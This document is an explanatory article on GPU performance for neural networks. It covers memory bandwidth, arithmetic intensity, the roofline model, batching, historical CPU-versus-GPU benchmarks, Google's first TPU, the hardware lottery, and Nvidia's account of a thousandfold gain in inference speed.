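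Real programs need more than this minimum, since latency grows when the memory is busy and threads also spend time on other things. Elafrou and Thomas Collignon ran their c + a × b kernel on an H100 with lists of 268 million numbers. With the SMs half full of threads and one element per thread, the kernel used 25% of the memory bandwidth and took 5.0 milliseconds. With the SMs full, it used 51% and took 2.5 milliseconds. With the SMs half full but four elements per thread, it used 82% and took 1.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic and the chip were the same each time, so the threefold speedup came entirely from how the program organised its reads.

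Issuing more reads per thread can reduce bandwidth. In one of Manjunath and Ramachandra M's tests, bandwidth was about 3,050 gigabytes per second when each thread issued two 16-byte reads at a time, and 35% lower when each issued eight. Little's law explains why the extra reads didn't help, since the threads were already requesting 4.3 megabytes at a time, well over the minimum, but it doesn't explain why bandwidth fell. The drop occurred on two separate chips, and the paper doesn't identify the cause. A newer type of instruction, which copies data into an SM's shared memory without using registers, delivered 2.1 to 2.9 times the bandwidth of comparable ordinary reads when many were outstanding.

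The requirement also rises with each generation. The B200's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, and Chips and Cheese found its latency somewhat higher than the H100's. Even at the H100's latency, the B200 would need 2.8 megabytes in flight. It has only 148 SMs, and each still holds at most 64 warps, according to Nvidia's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*. Each thread on a fully occupied B200 must therefore have about 9 bytes in flight, compared with 4.4 on the H100. A program that just managed to keep the H100's memory busy may need rewriting to do the same on the B200.

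### Why matrix multiplication fits

A GPU can read memory at full speed and still leave its arithmetic units partly idle. The H100 can read about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second, but its tensor cores can do about 990 trillion operations per second on numbers of that size. To use the tensor cores fully, a program has to do nearly 600 operations for every number it reads.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does per byte it moves to or from memory. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers has a very low intensity, because each addition reads two numbers from memory and writes one back, or one operation for every 6 bytes.

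Multiplying two square matrices is very different. Each entry of the result combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. If the matrices have n rows and n columns, one entry takes n multiplications and about n additions. There are n² entries, so the whole product takes about 2n³ operations. The program has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits each. Therefore

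arithmetic intensity = 2n³ / 6n² = n / 3 operations per byte

For n = 4,096, this is 1,365 operations per byte. The number of operations grows with the cube of n and the data only with the square, because the multiplication uses each input number n times. The entries of the result don't depend on each other, so the program can compute all 16.8 million of them in parallel.

The formula assumes each number moves between main memory and the chip only once. An SM is too small to hold matrices of this size, so programs divide the result into tiles. For a tile of 128 by 128 entries, an SM can keep 16,384 running totals in its registers, which takes 64 of their 256 kilobytes. It reads 128 numbers from each input matrix, does 16,384 multiplications and as many additions with them, then reads the next 256. That is 64 operations per byte read, which is far too few.

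SMs make up the difference by sharing data through the L2 cache, since those working on tiles in the same row or column need many of the same numbers. If 132 SMs work on a rectangle of 11 by 12 tiles, and the chip reads each number from main memory only once, it does about 735 operations per byte. The large register files and the shared cache are therefore as important to fast matrix multiplication as the arithmetic units. In the B200, Nvidia added another 256 kilobytes of storage per SM just for the tensor cores.

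### The roofline model

The roofline model combines peak performance and memory bandwidth in one formula:

highest possible FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A graph of attainable performance against arithmetic intensity rises in a straight line and then goes flat. Programs on the sloping part are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed them up, while programs on the flat part are compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

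The corner of the roof is the break-even point, which is peak performance divided by memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts the 16-bit peak of the B200's most powerful variant at 2,500 TFLOP/s, 153% above the H100's, which implies about 990 TFLOP/s for the H100. Dividing that figure by the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second gives a break-even point of 296 operations per byte. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n/3 operations per byte, so it becomes compute-bound on the H100 when n exceeds about 890.

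Break-even points have risen considerably because peak performance has grown faster than bandwidth. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of online notes, gives 29 for the P100 of 2016, 139 for the V100 of 2017, which introduced tensor cores, and 156 for the A100. It gives 591 for the H100, but that figure uses the doubled peak that Nvidia quotes for matrices with zeros in a fixed pattern, which most networks don't have. Without the doubling, the H100's break-even point is about 295. The ordinary version of the B200, at 2,250 TFLOP/s and 8 terabytes per second, is slightly lower at 281.

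The model gives an upper limit because it assumes that a program always has enough data in flight and overlaps its reads perfectly with its arithmetic. But it is good for identifying which resource limits a program. In *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, Guo, Zadouri and Dao classify matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, as compute-bound. They classify nearly everything else in a neural network as memory-bound, including the steps that rescale numbers between matrix products.

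Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is memory-bound because it does only a handful of operations on each number. Guo and colleagues wrote a softmax kernel for the H100 that moved 3.01 terabytes per second, 90% of the rated bandwidth. On the longest lists, it was about 50% faster than the kernel PyTorch generated automatically, which moved data just as fast but read the input twice instead of once. Programmers can speed up memory-bound steps by moving less data, but a chip with more FLOP/s doesn't help.

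This limits how much a network gains from faster matrix arithmetic, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. Suppose that matrix products take 80% of a training run's time and memory-bound steps take the other 20%. Making the matrix arithmetic ten times faster then speeds up the run by a factor of 1 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. No increase in peak FLOP/s could make the run more than five times faster unless the memory also improves or the software moves less data.

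### Why batches matter

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, by a vector that represents a piece of the input. In a language model, each vector represents one token, which is a word or part of a word.

Multiplying a matrix by a single vector makes poor use of a GPU. An n by n matrix holds n² weights, which take up 2n² bytes at 16 bits each. The multiplication uses each weight for one multiply and one add, or 2n² operations. The GPU therefore does about one operation per byte however large the matrix is, and the H100 can reach only 3.35 TFLOP/s, about 0.3% of its peak.

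Processing a batch of vectors together turns the calculation into a product of two matrices. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every vector in the batch. With B vectors, the program does 2Bn² operations and moves 2n² + 4Bn bytes, including the inputs and outputs, so that

arithmetic intensity = Bn / (n + 2B)

As long as B is much smaller than n, the intensity is roughly B. The roofline model gives these figures for one matrix with n = 8,192 on an H100:

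| Vectors in the batch | Operations per byte | Time for the batch | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 microseconds | 0.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 40 microseconds | 2.7% |
| 64 | 63 | 41 microseconds | 21% |
| 256 | 241 | 43 microseconds | 82% |
| 512 | 455 | 69 microseconds | 100% |

Processing a batch of 256 vectors instead of a single vector raises throughput 241-fold and latency by only 6%, because in both cases the chip spends most of the time reading the same 134 megabytes of weights. Beyond about 320 vectors, arithmetic limits the speed, and larger batches take proportionally longer.

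Large batches are easy to get in training. The complete texts are already available, so the model can process every token of every text in the batch at once, predicting each token from those before it. Eight texts of 4,096 tokens give 32,768 vectors. Multiplying them by the matrix in the table takes about 3,600 operations per byte, 12 times the break-even point. After this forward pass, a backward pass computes how each weight should change. It needs two matrix products of about the same size for each one in the forward pass, so it suits the GPU equally well.

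Generating text does not supply such batches, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that serves one user therefore has only one new vector to process at a time. A model with 30 billion 16-bit weights takes up 60 gigabytes, which just fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. The user gets at most 56 tokens per second, and the tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the tensor cores' speed would make no noticeable difference to the user, but storing the weights in 8 bits would nearly double the number of tokens per second. Reading the user's prompt is much more efficient, because all of its tokens are available from the start.

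Companies that run language models improve on this by generating tokens for many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. This doesn't work for attention, because for each new token the model has to read stored vectors for all the earlier tokens in that user's conversation, and each user has a different conversation. In the basic design, the chip does about one operation per byte of this stored data, no matter how many users share the batch, though some newer designs raise the ratio by using the same stored vectors several times. The stored data also has to fit in memory, and in the example above only 20 gigabytes remain for all the users' conversations.

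Some large models make batching even harder because they send each token to only a few of many sets of weights, called experts. If a layer sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 256 tokens gives each expert an average of 8 tokens. The intensity of the experts' matrix products then falls from about 240 operations per byte to about 8.

Speculative decoding also uses the idle arithmetic units, and it resembles branch prediction in a CPU. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and keeps only those before the first wrong one. The chip does more arithmetic but reads the large model's weights fewer times per token.

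### What still has to happen in order

Some of a neural network's computations must also run in sequence. Each layer depends on the output of the layer before it, and the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can finish only after the backward pass, and the next training step uses the adjusted weights. A model with 100 layers that trains for 500,000 steps therefore runs 100 million layer computations in sequence, counting the forward and backward passes.

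The chain is less restrictive than the serial share in Amdahl's law, because each link contains an enormous amount of parallel work. In a 90-day run, each link takes about 78 milliseconds on average, and adding chips could shorten that considerably. To finish the run in one day, each link would have to average less than a millisecond, including the time the chips need to exchange results.

Developers can place successive groups of layers on different chips and send the batch through in portions. While the second group works on the first portion, the first group starts on the second. But the chips with later groups are idle at the start of a pass, and those with earlier groups are idle at the end. With p groups of layers and m equal portions, each chip is idle for a share (p − 1) / (m + p − 1) of the time. For eight groups, that is 47% with eight portions and 18% with 32. Using more, smaller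 portions reduces the idle time but also makes the matrix products smaller, and eventually they become memory-bound.

Dividing the batch among chips that each hold a copy of the weights runs into a similar limit. If 1,024 chips share the batch of 32,768 tokens, each gets 32, and its intensity falls to about 32 operations per byte, a ninth of the break-even point. Developers therefore enlarge the batch as they add chips. At first this lets them train the model in fewer steps, because a larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change. Once that estimate is good enough, doubling the batch hardly reduces the number of steps, and most of the extra computation is wasted. After that, shortening a run depends mainly on making each step faster, which requires faster chips and faster links between them.

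## Experiments that compared CPUs and GPUs on neural networks

Researchers were training neural networks on video-game graphics cards years before Nvidia designed a chip for the purpose. From 2009 several groups measured how much faster GPUs were than CPUs, and some reported speedups of 40 to 70 times. In 2010 engineers at Intel tuned a set of other programs for both kinds of chip and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. These results are compatible, because the speedup depends heavily on how well the researchers wrote the CPU program.

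### Four experiments, 2009 to 2013

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed the training of deep belief networks, which learn patterns in unlabelled data one layer at a time. They compared Nvidia's GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 arithmetic units, with the dual-core, 3.16-gigahertz CPU in the same computer, which ran the faster of two well-tuned matrix libraries. The GPU times include copying data to the card. The table gives the time to process one million examples, in total and per million weights.

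| Weights in the layer | CPU | GPU | Speedup | CPU, per million weights | GPU, per million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9 | 843 s | 65 s |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 | 712 s | 44 s |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 | 2,539 s | 37 s |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 | 2,781 s | 38 s |

Between the second row and the third, the speedup rose mainly because the CPU's time per weight increased 3.6-fold, while the GPU's fell by only 15%. Raina and colleagues attribute the rising speedup to the GPU's efficiency with large matrices, but if the CPU's time per weight had stayed the same, the largest speedup would have been about 19-fold. The training method takes roughly ten operations per weight for each example, so on the largest layer the CPU did about 3.6 billion operations per second, or 7% of its two cores' theoretical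 peak. The CPU program evidently handled large layers badly, but the published times aren't enough to identify the cause.

On the GPU, a four-layer network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks. The group also sped up sparse coding, another way of learning from unlabelled images, by 5 to 15 times. That test compared their new parallel algorithm on the GPU with existing Matlab code on the CPU, so the speedup reflects the change of algorithm as well as the change of chip.

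A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used the same card to train networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they reported that the GPU ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than a four-core Core2 Quad. Their best network had 12 million weights and took 114 hours to train; the CPU would have needed about half a year. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with the previous record of 39. They used a plain network and a decades-old training algorithm, and concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

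Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in 2012 on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which took five to six days on two GTX 580s. Huang later compared this run with the DGX-2. The researchers didn't time the training on a CPU, so their work is evidence about accuracy rather than speed. For 15.3% of the test images, the correct label was not among AlexNet's top five guesses, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up in that year's ImageNet contest. They wrote that GPU memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate had limited the size of the network.

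In 2012, researchers at Google and Stanford trained a network with more than a billion weights on still images from YouTube, using 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for a few days. Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a similar network, with 1.8 billion weights, in a couple of days on three servers with four GTX 680 GPUs each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). As in the earlier experiment, some of its artificial neurons learned to respond selectively to faces, although nobody had labelled the images. The best one separated faces from other pictures with 88% accuracy. The group then used 16 servers to train a network six times larger, whose best face neuron did slightly worse.

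### Intel's tuned comparison

In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (2010), Lee, Kim and colleagues examined claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. All twelve researchers worked for Intel. They tested 14 small programs with plenty of parallel work, such as matrix multiplication, sorting and image filters, using the best code they could write or find for each chip. The GPU was again the GTX 280, and the CPU was Intel's four-core Core i7-960.

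The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was 3.9 times as fast at multiplying matrices (364 billion operations per second against 94 billion) and 2.8 times as fast at convolution, the filtering operation that AlexNet relies on. Its largest advantage, about 15 times, was in a collision-detection program that could use the GPU's circuits for drawing textures. The CPU was faster at sorting, where its larger cache halved the number of passes over the data, and at a physics program whose threads often had to wait for one another.

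The two chips' specifications make a hundredfold gap implausible. The GTX 280 had at most 9 times the peak arithmetic speed of the Core i7 and 4.4 times the memory bandwidth. Unless a program can use special-purpose circuits on the GPU, a speedup larger than these ratios means the CPU program leaves much of the CPU's capacity unused.

Researchers can easily exaggerate a GPU's advantage by accident if they compare it with a poorly tuned CPU program. The Core i7 has four cores, and each can apply one instruction to four numbers at once. A simple program that runs on one core and handles one number at a time gets at most a sixteenth of the chip's peak. A GPU that is 2.5 times as fast as a well-tuned CPU program will be 40 times as fast as this one. Poor use of the cache can widen the gap further. Other researchers had reported a GPU speedup of 114 times for a simulation of fluid flow. Lee and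 colleagues reduced it to 5 times, close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, by spreading the CPU version over all the cores, rearranging its data and using the four-number instructions.

Andy Keane, Nvidia's general manager of GPU computing, replied within days. According to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs*, he called it "a rare day in the world of technology" when a competitor announces that a company's product is up to 14 times faster. TechSpot reported his complaint that Intel had tested an outdated GPU instead of Fermi, Nvidia's new generation. The GTX 280 was 16 months older than the CPU, but the first Fermi card had only about 1.4 times the GTX 280's peak speed and 1.3 times its bandwidth, so a newer card could not have produced a hundredfold gap. Lee and colleagues had also favoured the GPU by leaving out the time to copy data to and from the card.

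Tom's Hardware's *Intel* also quotes Keane's objection that it was unclear which programs Intel had run, but Intel's paper lists all 14. HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* reports a better objection from him, that Intel's tuning might not be typical of real CPU programs. If most programmers never tune their CPU code, moving to a GPU may well make their programs 40 times faster. They would benefit from that speedup, but it would reflect differences in programming effort as well as in hardware.

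Intel had an obvious interest in the result, but a separate study by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at Georgia Tech also found a much smaller GPU advantage once the code for both chips was well optimised. That study, discussed in HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010), compared the chips on three typical scientific computations.

### What tuning leaves of the speedups

None of Intel's 14 programs was a neural network, but Intel's measurements can still be used to check the neural-network experiments. Cireşan and colleagues didn't state how they had tuned their CPU program. They wrote that spreading the work over several cores was "not easy" and that a fourfold gain from special instructions was "not enough", so the program may have used neither. Full use of both could in theory have cut the GPU's speedup from 40 times to 2.5 times, but the real gap would probably have been wider. They trained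 on one image at a time, so the chip had to read every weight again for each image, and the best network was too large for a CPU's cache. Memory bandwidth would therefore have limited the speed, which suggests the GPU would have been four or five times as fast as a Core i7.

A similar estimate is possible for AlexNet, which takes about 1.4 billion operations per image in the forward pass and three times as many in training. Krizhevsky's group went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, or roughly 4.7 × 10^17 operations in total. At the 94 billion operations per second that Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication, one Core i7 would have needed 58 days. The two GPUs were therefore about ten times as fast as one well-programmed CPU, or five times each. This estimate overstates the CPU's speed, since no real program runs a whole network as fast as its matrix multiplications.

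On the same figures, 16,000 tuned CPU cores could do about 376 trillion operations per second, and the 12 GPUs in Coates's three servers could do about 10 trillion. The CPU cluster must have left nearly all of its capacity unused, even if its cores were several times slower than Intel's. The most likely reason is slow communication between machines. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying one gigabyte of weights over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds, while a GPU needs only milliseconds per image to compute the changes to them. They linked their servers with InfiniBand, a much faster network. Their result depended heavily on fitting the job into three closely connected machines, so it does not show that one GPU equals 1,300 CPU cores.

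A fivefold speedup still mattered because it let researchers try many more designs in a year. University groups could also afford gaming cards.

### Why the gap grew, and where CPUs still compete

In 2010, GPUs multiplied matrices faster than CPUs mainly because they had more arithmetic units of an ordinary kind. Nvidia then began to design chips for neural networks, with narrower number formats and tensor cores, which do not speed up sorting programs. The H100's peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second is about 2,700 times the speed that Lee and colleagues measured on the GTX 280. This compares a peak with a measurement, and 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic, but no CPU has improved by a similar factor.

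Memory bandwidth grew far less, from 141 gigabytes per second on the GTX 280 to 3,350 on the H100, and CPUs have kept up better on this measure. A server CPU with twelve channels of 6,400-megatransfer DDR5 memory can read up to 614 gigabytes per second (12 channels × 8 bytes × 6.4 billion transfers). The H100 has 5.5 times as much bandwidth and the B200 13 times. A CPU can therefore be a reasonable choice for generating text for one user, which is limited by memory bandwidth. The model with 30 billion 16-bit weights, which produces at most 56 tokens per second on an H100, could reach about 10 on such a CPU. The server's memory can also hold models far too large for one GPU. With many users in a batch, arithmetic becomes the limit and the GPU is much faster, although Intel's server CPUs have also had matrix units since 2023.

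### Google's first TPU

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a good test of whether neural networks need GPUs specifically. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. It designed the TPU for inference, installed it from 2015 and kept buying GPUs for training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two GPUs on Nvidia's K80 card, using six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work.

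With the six networks weighted by how much Google used each, the K80 chip was 1.9 times as fast as the CPU, and the TPU was 29 times as fast. With a geometric mean, which counts all six equally, the figures are 1.1 and 14.5. The TPU has a grid of 65,536 units that multiply and add 8-bit integers. Data pass from one unit to the next, which avoids many memory reads. Control circuits take up 2% of the chip, which has no caches, branch prediction or multithreading.

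The TPU shows that the large gains come from dense matrix arithmetic, which a chip can provide without resembling a GPU. It is less clear that they come from favouring throughput over latency. Google's services had to answer quickly. For the network below, 99% of requests had to finish within about 7 milliseconds. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the K80's poor performance to its throughput-oriented design, which needs large batches to work well.

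| Chip | Batch size | 99% of requests finish within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 16 | 7.2 ms | 5,482 |
| CPU | 64 | 21.3 ms | 13,194 |
| GPU | 16 | 6.7 ms | 13,461 |
| GPU | 64 | 8.3 ms | 36,465 |
| TPU | 200 | 7.0 ms | 225,000 |
| TPU | 250 | 10.0 ms | 280,000 |

These numbers only partly support the explanation. The time limit reduced the CPU's throughput by nearly as large a fraction as the GPU's, so the GPU's lead over the CPU was similar with the limit (2.5 times) and without it (2.8 times). A simpler reason for the small lead is that Google ran the K80 at a reduced clock speed to limit power use and cooling needs. At that speed, one K80 chip had only about twice the CPU's peak arithmetic rate and three times its memory bandwidth. The limit matters much more for the TPU's lead over the GPU, which is 17 times with it and 8 times without. The GPU's throughput is also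 sensitive to the exact limit, since 1.3 milliseconds more would have let it handle 2.7 times as many requests.

Another part of the TPU's lead came from its use of 8-bit integers, while the CPU and GPU ran the networks in floating point. When Google's engineers wrote an 8-bit version of one network for the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times faster. If the other five networks had sped up as much, the TPU's weighted lead over the CPU would fall from 29 times to about 8. The TPU also used less power, at 40 watts compared with the CPU's 145.

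### The hardware lottery

The experiments so far compared how well different chips ran a given network, but researchers also chose their networks to suit the chips. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her main example, researchers had most of the algorithms needed for deep neural networks by 1989, but the field took about two more decades to accept these networks. She argues that this was largely because CPUs were badly suited to matrix multiplication.

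The experiments give this argument some direct support. Coates and colleagues first wrote GPU code for a network in which each neuron took input from its own small patch of the image. The code reached only 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared the same patch, which turned the work into ordinary matrix products and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion operations per second. AlexNet didn't fit in one card's memory, so its designers split it into two halves that exchanged data only at certain layers.

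The argument is weaker as an explanation of the long delay. Hooker supports it with the 16,000-core experiment, which she says a later group repeated with "only two CPU cores and four GPUs". That group, Coates and colleagues, in fact used three servers with a total of 12 GPUs and 24 CPU cores. The CPU cluster's network also limited its speed, as did its processors. AlexNet also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1989. If one CPU could have trained it in about two months, GPUs probably brought its success forward by a few years, not decades.

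Before the transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models, the leading translation systems used recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and need each result before they can start on the next. With eight texts of 4,096 tokens, a recurrent layer can work on only eight vectors at once, and by the roofline model an H100 would then run at about 3% of its peak. A transformer can process all 32,768 tokens together during training. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017, gave this parallel training as a reason for dropping recurrence. Google's TPU also sped up recurrent networks less than convolutional ones. In Jouppi's test, it ran the two convolutional networks 40 and 71 times as fast as the CPU, but the two recurrent ones only 3.5 and 1.2 times as fast.

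Hardware therefore clearly influenced the choice, but it is unclear whether it made the worse idea win. Vaswani's smaller model translated English into German better than any earlier published system, and the group estimated that training it took about a seventh of the computation of Google's earlier recurrent system. They estimated computation by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and a typical speed for each, so a network that left its GPUs half idle would still count as having used them fully. This means the estimate can't show whether the transformer was a better design regardless of the chip or just a better fit for GPUs. Hooker concedes that, in general, nobody can observe how an idea would have done on hardware that was never built.

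The success of parallel hardware was probably not just luck, although the word "lottery" suggests it was. Since Dennard scaling ended, parallel arithmetic has been much easier to add than single-thread speed, so a network that trains in a long sequence of small steps would have been at a disadvantage on almost any chip. Designers of newer recurrent models, such as Mamba (2023), have therefore arranged the calculation so that training can run in parallel. The bias toward large, dense matrices is more of an accident. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

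Models also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can direct hardware design, and recommends that they create a market for new chips by developing algorithms for them before they exist. Tensor cores and the TPU both came after neural networks had succeeded on gaming cards. Hardware alone therefore doesn't decide which models succeed, but the influence of models on chips may make the next change harder, because chip makers follow ideas that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Text diffusion would probably still run well on those chips, since most text-diffusion models are built from transformer layers and work on many tokens at once. A design that needed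 irregular memory access or long chains of small steps would be at a much greater disadvantage.

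## Nvidia's account of a thousandfold gain on one chip

The peak inference speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU rose about a thousandfold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to about 4,000 trillion on the H100 in 2022. That is a doubling every year, which matches the strong version of Huang's law. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a keynote at the Hot Chips conference, Dally (2023) divided the gain into four factors.

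| Source of the gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | From 32 bits per number to 16 and then 8 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | From one multiplication and addition per instruction to whole small matrices |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | From 28 nanometres to 5 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | Hardware that skips half of the multiplications |
| All four together | 1,000 | |

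Dally marks each factor as approximate, and the speeds behind them are theoretical peaks. For example, NVIDIA's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator* lists 2,688 arithmetic units running at 732 megahertz. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the chip's peak is 3.94 trillion operations per second (2,688 × 2 × 732 million).

| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Arithmetic behind the peak | Gain over previous chip |
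|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, 2012 | 3.94 | 32-bit | |
| M40, 2015 | 6.84 | 32-bit | 1.7 times |
| P100, 2016 | 21.2 | 16-bit | 3.1 times |
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 16-bit, tensor cores | 5.9 times |
| Q8000, 2018 | 261 | 8-bit, tensor cores | 2.1 times |
| A100, 2020 | 1,248 | 8-bit, tensor cores, sparsity | 4.8 times |
| H100, 2022 | 4,000 | 8-bit, tensor cores, sparsity | 3.2 times |

### Fewer bits per number

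A chip multiplies binary numbers much as people do long multiplication: it multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 8-bit integers have 64 pairs of bits to multiply and two 32-bit integers have 1,024, so a 32-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as much circuitry. An adder's size grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

Dally's slides list the energy and area of these circuits in a 45-nanometre process. The energy figures come from Mark Horowitz of Stanford University.

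| Operation | Energy, picojoules | Area, square micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |

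With four times as many bits, the integer multiplier is 12 times as large and the adder about four times. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a significand that holds its digits. The multiplier only has to multiply the significands, which have 24 bits in the 32-bit format FP32 and 11 bits in the 16-bit format FP16, counting a leading 1 that neither format stores. The square of 24/11 is 4.8, close to the 4.7-fold difference in size between the FP32 and FP16 multipliers.

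Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. In FP32 this takes 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 picojoules. Multiplying 8-bit integers and adding the result to a 32-bit total takes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 picojoules, about 15 times less. Dally gets nearly the same figure by counting each halving of the bits as a fourfold gain.

The savings are useful only if the network still works. Researchers found that many calculations gave equally accurate answers with fewer bits, according to StatNano's (2023) copy of an IEEE Spectrum article on the keynote. The H100 has two 8-bit floating-point formats, one slightly more precise and the other with a slightly wider range, and Nvidia's software chooses between them.

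Shorter numbers also reduce data traffic, which uses far more energy than arithmetic. Reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules, as much as about 170 FP32 multiplications. But traffic falls only in proportion to the number of bits, so a step limited by memory bandwidth runs at most four times faster, not 16 times, with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones.

On any one chip, peak speed also rises less with shorter number formats than Dally's factor suggests. Dally, Keckler and Kirk, in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (2021), give the P100's peak as 10.6 trillion operations per second in FP32 and 21.3 trillion in FP16, a factor of two. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists tensor-core peaks of 989 trillion with TF32, 1,979 trillion with FP16 and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers, which is again a factor of two at each step. A likely reason is that the registers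 and wires that supply the multipliers shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. The H100 comparison isn't a pure test of going from 32 to 16 bits, because TF32 has FP32's exponent but FP16's shorter significand.

The Next Platform's *A Peek Into The Future Of AI Inference At Nvidia* (2023) therefore splits the same thousandfold gain differently, attributing a factor of 4 to the move from 32 bits to 8, 2.5 to process and clock speed together, and 100 to the rest of the chip's design. With the shorter numbers, each multiplier needed about one-sixteenth the resources, but a whole chip ran about four times faster. Which figure is right depends on whether the gain from formats includes the other changes needed to feed the extra multipliers.

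### More arithmetic per instruction

Before a GPU does arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers from its registers. Dally estimates that this overhead takes about 30 picojoules of energy per instruction, after adjusting all his figures to a 45-nanometre process. An instruction that does more arithmetic spreads the same overhead over more operations.

The most complex arithmetic instruction on the K20X was the fused multiply-add, or FMA, which does one multiplication and one addition. In FP16, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, and the overhead takes 20 times as much energy. Nvidia then added an instruction that multiplies four pairs of numbers and sums the results. It appears in Dally's slides as DP4A, or HDP4A for the 16-bit version.

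The V100's tensor cores introduced the HMMA (half-precision matrix multiply-accumulate) instruction, which multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds the product to a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction does 128 operations. IMMA, which arrived with the Q8000's generation, does the same for 8 × 8 matrices of 8-bit integers. Each of its 64 entries takes eight multiplications and eight additions, for a total of 1,024 operations.

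| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic energy, picojoules | With overhead, picojoules | Per operation, picojoules | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMA, 16-bit | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 95% |
| DP4A, 16-bit | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 | 83% |
| HMMA, 16-bit | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 | 21% |
| IMMA, 8-bit | 1,024 | 160 | 190 | 0.19 | 16% |

Dally's figures of 2,000% and 500% express overhead as a share of the arithmetic, but his 22% and 16% express it as a share of the total, so the two pairs aren't directly comparable.

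Energy per operation falls 14-fold from FMA to HMMA, close to Dally's factor of 12.5. Nearly all of this drop comes from the larger instruction, since both use 16-bit inputs. A chip with a fixed power budget can use the saving to do more operations per second. Energy per operation falls another sixfold from HMMA to IMMA, mostly because of the change to 8-bit integers, which Dally counts under number formats.

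CPUs have far more overhead per instruction than GPUs. On the ARM A15, a simple CPU core, an instruction takes about 250 picojoules, but a 16-bit addition needs only 0.032 picojoules. GPUs were already more energy-efficient before tensor cores because they have no branch prediction and share each instruction across a warp.

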